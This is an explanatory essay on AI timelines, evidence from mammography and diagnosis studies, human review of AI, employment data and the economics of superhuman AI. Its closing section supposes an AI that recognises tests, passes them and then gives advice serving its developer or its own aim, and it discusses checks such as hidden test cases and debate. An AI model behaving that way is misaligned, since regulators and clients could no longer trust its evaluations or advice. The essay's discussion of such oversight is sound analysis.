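The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. The update's forecasters all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only even odds that it would come before 2029. The forecasters put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research.

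Sceptics doubt that such a speed-up would last. Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor expect AI to be a "normal technology" like electricity or the internet, with large effects that spread over decades. Burtsev's model doesn't forecast dates, but it shows how a real acceleration could fade. He assumes that progress gets harder as a field approaches the limit of what its current methods can achieve. For illustration, he places AGI halfway to that limit and superintelligence 80% of the way. The table uses his formula for the growing difficulty, σ = 2/(1 − x), where x is the fraction of the distance to the limit already covered. The two values for χa, the gain that survives, are made up.

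| Position | Difficulty, σ | R with a gain of 3 | R with a gain of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today (x = 0) | 2 | 1.5 | 6 |
| AGI (x = 0.5) | 4 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Superintelligence (x = 0.8) | 10 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

With a gain of 3, AI research amplifies itself today but stops a third of the way along, before AGI. Progress continues after that, but each improvement helps the next one less. With a gain of 12, the amplification lasts until after superintelligence. A laboratory in either case would report today that AI was speeding up its work, so the AI Futures Project's main evidence can't by itself distinguish between the two. One would have to measure the gain and the growing difficulty over several generations of models, and Burtsev notes that existing tests cover only parts of the loop. A new method could also move the limit further away, which would favour the faster forecast.

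Recent surprises have mostly gone against the sceptics, since nearly all forecasters expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unresolved for years longer. But that surprise was in mathematics, where a checker can judge an answer within a day. Replacing AI researchers is somewhat similar, because many of their results come back in days or weeks. Beating top experts at virtually everything would also mean beating them at developing new drugs and materials and at running companies, where a system ready in 2027 might need years to find out whether its ideas were any good.

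## What it would mean for human professionals

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work helped start the current wave of AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because neural networks would read scans better within five years. On some scans AI now finds more cancers than a radiologist does, but hospitals still employ radiologists, and many can't hire enough.

Hinton's forecast combined three questions that can have different answers: whether an AI outperforms the expert; whether, if it does, the two together still outperform the AI alone; and whether the expert keeps the job. The expert could keep or lose the job whatever the answers to the first two.

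### Reading mammograms

Breast screening offers some of the best evidence. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram, but several countries have too few radiologists to do this, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. A Swedish trial tested whether AI could take over part of the work. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the full results for almost 106,000 women. For half the women, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. For the other half, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and marked suspicious areas.

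| | AI and radiologists | Radiologists only |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | About 6.4 | About 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main purpose was to check that screening with AI wouldn't miss more cancers that then appeared between screenings. There were 12% fewer of these cancers with AI, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 35% fewer to 18% more. The interim results had already shown that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, ecancer reports.

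Screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 were found between screenings. Many of the extra cancers would presumably have surfaced later, and finding those early is the purpose of screening. Others might never have caused harm, and telling how many will take longer follow-up.

The trial shows that radiologists with AI do at least as well as radiologists without it, with much less work, but it doesn't show how AI would do alone. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared an AI system directly with the first human reader on about 116,000 past cases from five screening services. The AI found 9.3 cancers per 1,000 women and the human reader found 7.5, but the AI would also have called back about ten more women per 1,000 for further tests.

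An older Danish study suggests why the combination works. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* set an AI system to match the average first reader's sensitivity and ran it on 249,402 screenings done from 2014 to 2018.

| Flagged by | Cancers that screening had found | Cancers diagnosed between screenings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
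| First radiologist | 1,252 | 39 | 1,291 |
| AI | 1,166 | 126 | 1,292 |

The totals are practically equal, but the AI and the radiologists missed different cancers, so each can catch some of the other's mistakes. The comparison slightly favours the radiologists, because a cancer counted as found at screening only if radiologists had flagged it.

### Diagnosing the hardest cases

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, found a far larger gap between doctors and AI. It turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into an interactive test. The doctor or AI starts with a few sentences about the patient, asks questions, orders tests at realistic prices, and commits to one diagnosis. A language model with access to the case file answers the questions and invents plausible results for tests that the patient's real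 doctors never ordered.

Microsoft's system has a single model play a panel of five doctors. One argues against the leading theory, and another objects to expensive tests. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and got the diagnosis right for $795.

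| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Microsoft's system, economical version | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Microsoft's system, most accurate version | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The doctors worked under unusual conditions. All 21 were generalists, 17 of them in primary care, and they had to diagnose rare diseases from every branch of medicine. They couldn't use search engines, language models or other online sources, because the published cases are online. In ordinary practice, a doctor would look things up, ask a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist. The doctors spent an average of 12 minutes on each case, and the best of them got 41% right.

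There were also no healthy patients in the test, so it couldn't measure how often the system would diagnose a serious disease in someone who only had a cold. The results are good evidence that a language model knows more medicine than any one generalist can remember, but not much evidence about how it compares with a hospital, where generalists and specialists share the work. Nori and colleagues ask whether the fair comparison is with one physician or a whole team. Good's and DeepMind's definitions of superintelligence differ on the same choice.

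### Law and other office work

In a comparison that the testing company Vals AI published in October 2025, lawyers answered about 200 legal research questions with their usual tools, except generative AI, and scored 69%. Four AI products scored between 74% and 78%. Legal research suits AI because nearly all the information it requires is written down. But clients seldom present their problems as research questions, and part of a lawyer's skill is finding out which facts a client has left out.

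OpenAI's GDPval test covers 44 occupations, including law, nursing and accountancy. Experts in each occupation compare a professional's work with a model's, without knowing which is which, and pick the better one. In September 2025 the best model equalled or beat the professionals on just under half of the tasks. By December GPT-5.2 did so on about 71%, and models have improved a good deal since. But the tasks come with clear instructions and all the necessary files, unlike the ordinary work at Epoch AI, where the leading models fell short. So AI already outperforms many professionals on well-specified tasks, but it is much less clear that it outperforms them at the job as a whole.

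### When a human check helps

Many people assume that an expert who checks an AI's answers can only improve them. Whether this is true depends on how often the expert is wrong to intervene. Suppose an AI is right with probability a. A reviewer corrects a share d of its wrong answers, but also overrules a share f of its right ones. After review, the share of right answers is

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d

so the review helps only if d/f is larger than a/(1 − a). The table assumes a reviewer who corrects half of the errors and spoils one right answer in twenty.

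| AI alone | After review |
|---|---|
| 80% | 86% |
| 90% | 90.5% |
| 95% | 92.8% |
| 99% | 94.6% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but goes from useful to harmful as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to wrongly overrule. If the AI is right 99% of the time, this reviewer helps only if they overrule fewer than about one in 200 of its right answers.

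In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. People with AI usually did better than people without it, but on average they did worse than the better of the two working alone. Compared with that better performer, teams tended to gain when it was the person and lose when it was the AI. They lost most often on decisions and did better at creating things such as text. In another 2024 study, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. Access to the model raised the typical score only from 74% to 76%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who didn't have it.

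Reviewers can also fail by agreeing too easily. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists judged about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

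Most of these experiments used much weaker AI than today's, so the case against human review of routine decisions is probably stronger now. The Swedish trial shows that people are more useful reviewing the cases where a second opinion is most likely to matter than approving everything. A reviewer also helps by knowing something the AI doesn't, for example from having seen the patient. A second reader of the same notes mostly adds another opinion.

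### Losing skill and gaining it

A reviewer also has to stay good at the work, and there is some evidence that using AI makes this harder. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients during the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% during the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

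The researchers suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the AI. This is plausible, but the study compared two periods, and other things changed between them. The centres did far more colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients in that period, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first. Loss of skill can't easily explain that, so the patients or the working conditions had probably changed too. The study is a good reason to test for loss of skill properly, but the six-point drop is not a reliable measure of it.

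Professional Go players got better after AI surpassed them. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a Go program to judge 5.8 million moves professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of their decisions had hardly changed for decades, then rose clearly after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and these were better than earlier novel moves. Some of the improvement must come from memorised openings, but memorisation alone would not have led players to come up with more new moves.

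Go players study with AI and then have to play without it. The doctors in Poland used AI as they worked and did not have to look for the growths themselves first. A randomised experiment with almost a thousand Turkish school pupils supports this explanation. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the other pupils in practice, but 17% worse in an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice scores even more and did not lower exam scores. Hospitals and law firms could copy the Go players by having staff commit to a judgement before they see the AI's, although AI would then save them less time.

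### More ideas than anyone can test

AI is also changing how people spend their time at work. In science, work is moving from producing ideas to testing them. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) combined data on 15 million uses of Google's Gemini with a survey of American and British scientists. The scientists reported that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spend on more research.

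Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 44% of the 637 scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Of those who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

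Google, which sells Gemini, led the research and recruited the scientists through online panels, which may attract keen users of AI. The figures are the scientists' own estimates, and the programmers in METR's trial badly misjudged how much time AI saved them. The reported shift is easier to believe than the exact number of hours, since someone still has to test a predicted protein in a living system. James Zou of Stanford, who develops automated research systems, told Hall that laboratories can automate some chemistry, but that work with animals is much harder to automate.

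If ideas are plentiful, choosing among them becomes more valuable. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu suggests that AI could help by scoring hypotheses for feasibility, novelty and expected value, but somebody still has to decide how much each criterion should count. About half of the scientists said that AI pushes their own work towards safer projects. They may also be letting AI make some of the choices. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of 1,819 academic scientists, found that scientists often ask AI what to investigate when they are exploring directions, but usually come up with specific questions themselves. They follow up on the AI's output, for example to have it checked or revised, after about a third of their requests.

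### Four sets of employment figures

None of this settles who keeps a job. The best-known American evidence comes from *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses the payroll records of millions of workers. It finds no sign of general job losses. But in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs, up from 15% a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap. Companies seem to be hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

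A study by France's central bank and the business school HEC Paris looked at permanent contracts for people aged 21 to 29. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that hires in the most exposed occupations, such as translation and journalism, were 28% lower in March 2026 than in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. In the least exposed occupations, they were 7.5% lower. Departures also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed, so young people in exposed jobs are mostly staying where they are. The summary of Banque de France's *Generative AI* adds that total employment doesn't differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

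A Statistics Canada study found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. In CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026), the economist Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the study, points to tariffs, immigration and the aftermath of the pandemic as competing explanations. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reports that worldwide call centre employment has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after rising in every earlier quarter since 2009.

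| Study | What it measures | Jobs most exposed to AI | Less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, US | Employment at ages 22–25, November 2022 to June 2026 | Down 11% | Up 10% |
| Banque de France | Permanent hires at ages 21–29, November 2022 to March 2026 | Down 28% | Down 7.5% |
| Statistics Canada | Hiring rate at ages 15–29, late 2022 to mid-2026 | From 3.2% to 3.0% | From 4.0% to 3.3% |
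| Revelio Labs, worldwide | Call centre employment since December 2023 | Down 5.3% | Not compared |

The Canadian pattern is the reverse of the other two, since youth hiring fell more in the jobs that AI should affect least. This is evidence against the idea that AI is the main reason young people everywhere struggle to find work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also list weaknesses in the American result. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it emerged before most people used generative AI, and national surveys show a smaller gap. Google economists blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026), but the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked. SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the US and Britain.

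In the United States, young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in occupations that rely on knowledge people pick up through practice. This fits the fact that language models learn from text. If the pattern continues, employers will be short of experienced workers in ten or fifteen years, because today's experienced workers got their practice in the junior jobs that companies are now filling less often.

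Call centres show how AI can reduce work in one place and increase it in another. The Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). If AI makes each worker 14% more productive, as earlier research by Brynjolfsson found for customer support, 12% fewer workers can handle the same calls. But AI also helps people work in a foreign language. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune that labour is easier to trade across countries when language is less of a barrier, so some of the remaining calls may move to Manila.

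### What executives forecast

The heads of AI companies expect much more than these figures show. Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20%. Suleyman said in February 2026 that within 12 to 18 months AI would fully automate most of the tasks done by lawyers, accountants and other people who work at a computer. Altman has said that customer support jobs would be "totally gone". *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (Sellers, 2026) contrasts his forecast with the growth in the Philippines.

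Many economists reply that automating tasks is different from eliminating jobs. Suppose AI does 60% of a lawyer's tasks and makes legal work correspondingly cheaper. Clients would then need only 40% as many lawyers for the same amount of work, but just as many as today if they wanted two and a half times as much. Demand for legal work could grow a lot because many people who need a lawyer now can't afford one, but demand for tax returns would grow far less.

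The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that companies could profitably automate only about 5% of tasks within ten years. He based this on what AI could do at the time, so the estimate now looks too low. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) is more cautious, concluding that AI can replace workers or make them more productive and so more sought after, but that existing studies don't yet show which effect is larger overall.

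The forecasts differ in how far they go beyond the data.

| Forecast | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| Young people's employment in exposed jobs keeps falling behind | Extends present data from the US and France, though not from Canada |
| Customer support jobs disappear | Extends a real decline, but 5.3% is a long way from 100% |
| AI eliminates half of entry-level office jobs by 2030 | Needs a sharp acceleration, though not superintelligence |
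| AI fully automates most computer work by August 2027 | Needs AI that reliably meets employers' standards |
| AI compresses 50 to 100 years of biology into 5 to 10 | Assumes AI close to superintelligence and much faster experiments |

Amodei's forecast needs the current trend to accelerate. The American gap, which measures only how far young workers in exposed jobs have fallen behind others of their age, grew by four points in a year. At that rate it would reach 50% in about eight years, around 2034. Amodei also made the forecast about biology. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) quotes it along with similar forecasts from Hassabis and Altman, and describes its own position as "cautiously ambivalent".

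Executives can rightly answer that employment figures always lag behind what AI can do. Companies take years to reorganise, and a company that plans to need fewer people usually begins by not replacing those who leave. Executives also know about models that the public hasn't seen, although their forecasts serve as publicity too.

### If AI were better at everything

No employment data can show what would happen if an AI were better than every professional at every task, but economic theory offers some guidance. According to the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the better party's time is limited. In this made-up example, an AI and a professional can each either review contracts or talk to patients.

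| | Contracts per hour | Consultations per hour |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 20 |
| Professional | 2 | 2 |

The AI is 50 times as fast as the professional at contracts and ten times as fast at consultations. If she spends an hour on two consultations, the AI saves six minutes, in which it can review ten contracts. She could review only two contracts herself in that hour, so she contributes more by taking the consultations. She can therefore do useful work as long as computing power is scarce.

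The same example shows how little she might earn. Nobody will pay her more for two consultations than the AI would charge. If an hour of the AI costs r, and a person and the AI do hᵢ and aᵢ units of task i in an hour, the highest wage anyone would pay is

w = r × the largest value of hᵢ/aᵢ

Here the largest value is 1/10, so if an hour of the AI costs $500, the professional can earn at most $50 an hour. If the price then falls fourfold each year, the minimum rate at which Genewein and colleagues expect computing costs to fall, her limit after five years is about five cents. She will still have a comparative advantage in something, but she may not be able to live on what people will pay for it. The number of working horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million around 1915 to about three million by 1960. Horses could presumably still do useful work, but it was no longer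 worth the cost of their feed.

Optimists point out that r, like any price, also depends on demand. If people keep finding valuable new uses for AI faster than companies can build chips and power stations, an hour of AI will stay expensive and wages can stay high. Falling wages would also matter less if AI made most goods very cheap, although it couldn't make land cheap, and data centres might compete with people for energy. In a 2025 paper, the economist Pascual Restrepo concludes that in such an economy wages approach the value of the computing power needed to do a person's work, while workers' share of all income falls towards zero. Most people would then have to live on something other than wages, such as shares in companies or payments from the state. People are in a better position than horses were, because they can own assets and vote.

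This argument also implies that people could still have paid work after a system meets the "human obsolescence" definition of superintelligence. The system would gain nothing from human advice, but there might not be enough chips to run it everywhere.

### Work that doesn't depend on skill

The wage limit doesn't apply to tasks that an AI by definition cannot do, because people want a person to do them. Some professional roles consist partly of such tasks.

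The law often requires somebody to answer for a decision. An engineer who signs the plans for a bridge can lose her licence or face a court if it falls down. An AI can't be held to account in this way, but its owner can be made to pay compensation. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. If developers or insurers accept liability for AI advice, the law may no longer require a professional's signature. If they refuse, companies may keep professionals on mainly to take the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. Few people would want this job, and few might be needed, because one person could sign many documents a day.

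The right to consent belongs to the person the decision affects. A lawyer may know better than her client what a case is worth, but only the client can accept a settlement. However skilled an AI becomes, it does not gain the right to decide for a patient whether to have an operation. This protects the roles of patients and clients much more than those of doctors and lawyers, who have to explain the options, because an AI might well explain them better.

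Many professionals expect trust to protect them because people want bad news from a human being, which is probably true of some people and some news. But in a 2023 study led by John Ayers, health professionals compared doctors' and ChatGPT's written answers to patients' questions without knowing which were which. They preferred ChatGPT's answers 79% of the time and rated them as more empathetic. The doctors had been answering strangers on an internet forum, so this is weak evidence about a consultation. Still, it suggests that people who prefer a human do so for some reason other than the quality of the words, perhaps because they value the company of someone who has chosen to be there, as they do with a priest or a friend.

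Choosing goals is the role that depends least on skill. Medical knowledge cannot determine whether a patient should prefer two good years or four bad ones, and an economic model cannot determine how much a country should sacrifice for future generations. Judges and elected officials have authority partly because of how they were chosen, so a machine with better judgement would not automatically gain that authority. But advisers influence goals, as AI does when scientists ask it what to investigate. Someone who always accepts an adviser's suggestion keeps only the formal right to choose. These roles could also employ far fewer people than the professions do now, because a hospital needs many more people to treat patients than to decide the goals of treatment.

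### Advice nobody can check

Altman and Brockman's proposed limit on superintelligence is partly meant to keep AI within what people can monitor. Without such a limit, an AI might give advice that no professional can check. Clients are used to a mild form of this problem. A patient can't judge a surgeon's technique, so they rely on the surgeon's licence and results, a second opinion and the chance to sue. But a licence depends on examiners who know more than the candidate, and no human examiner would know more than a superintelligence.

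An AI system can be judged by its results instead of by examiners. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone understood how it relieves pain, because patients who took it felt better. The Swedish trial tests AI in the same way, since researchers can count the cancers without knowing how the network judges a mammogram. A regulator could require such trials and keep checking random samples afterwards. But it takes a great many cases to detect rare failures. If a system makes no serious error in n independent cases, one can be 95% confident that its serious error rate is below about 3/n. To show at that confidence that it makes fewer than one serious error in 10,000 cases, a tester needs about 30,000 cases without any. A test of that size is feasible for mammograms but not for mergers or constitutional reforms.

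Another method is to ask for advice in a form that is easier to check than to produce, such as a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A lawyer can similarly confirm that each precedent the AI cites exists and supports the point, even if she would never have found the argument herself. But she could still miss anything the AI left out, such as a precedent for the other side.

A second AI could look for that. If two systems each give wrong advice in 2% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 0.04%. If they share half of their errors because they learned from the same text, both are wrong in at least 1%, and a client who assumes their errors are independent underestimates her risk by a factor of at least 25. Developers can also have the systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, two models debated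 questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. But every question had a definite answer in a text that the debaters could quote, unlike a dispute about whether to close a factory.

All of these methods assume that the system behaves the same in tests as it does when the result matters. An AI that can recognise a test might pass it and then give advice that serves its developer or some aim of its own. Regulators could make this harder by hiding test cases among real ones and by using systems from competing companies to check one another. A client can also limit the damage by taking advice in small, reversible steps and asking the system to predict the result of each step before she takes it. For example, a manager can try a new pricing scheme in three shops before using it in three hundred. A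 client can't try out an irreversible operation or a declaration of war in this way, so if she can't check the advice, she can judge it only by the system's record on other decisions.
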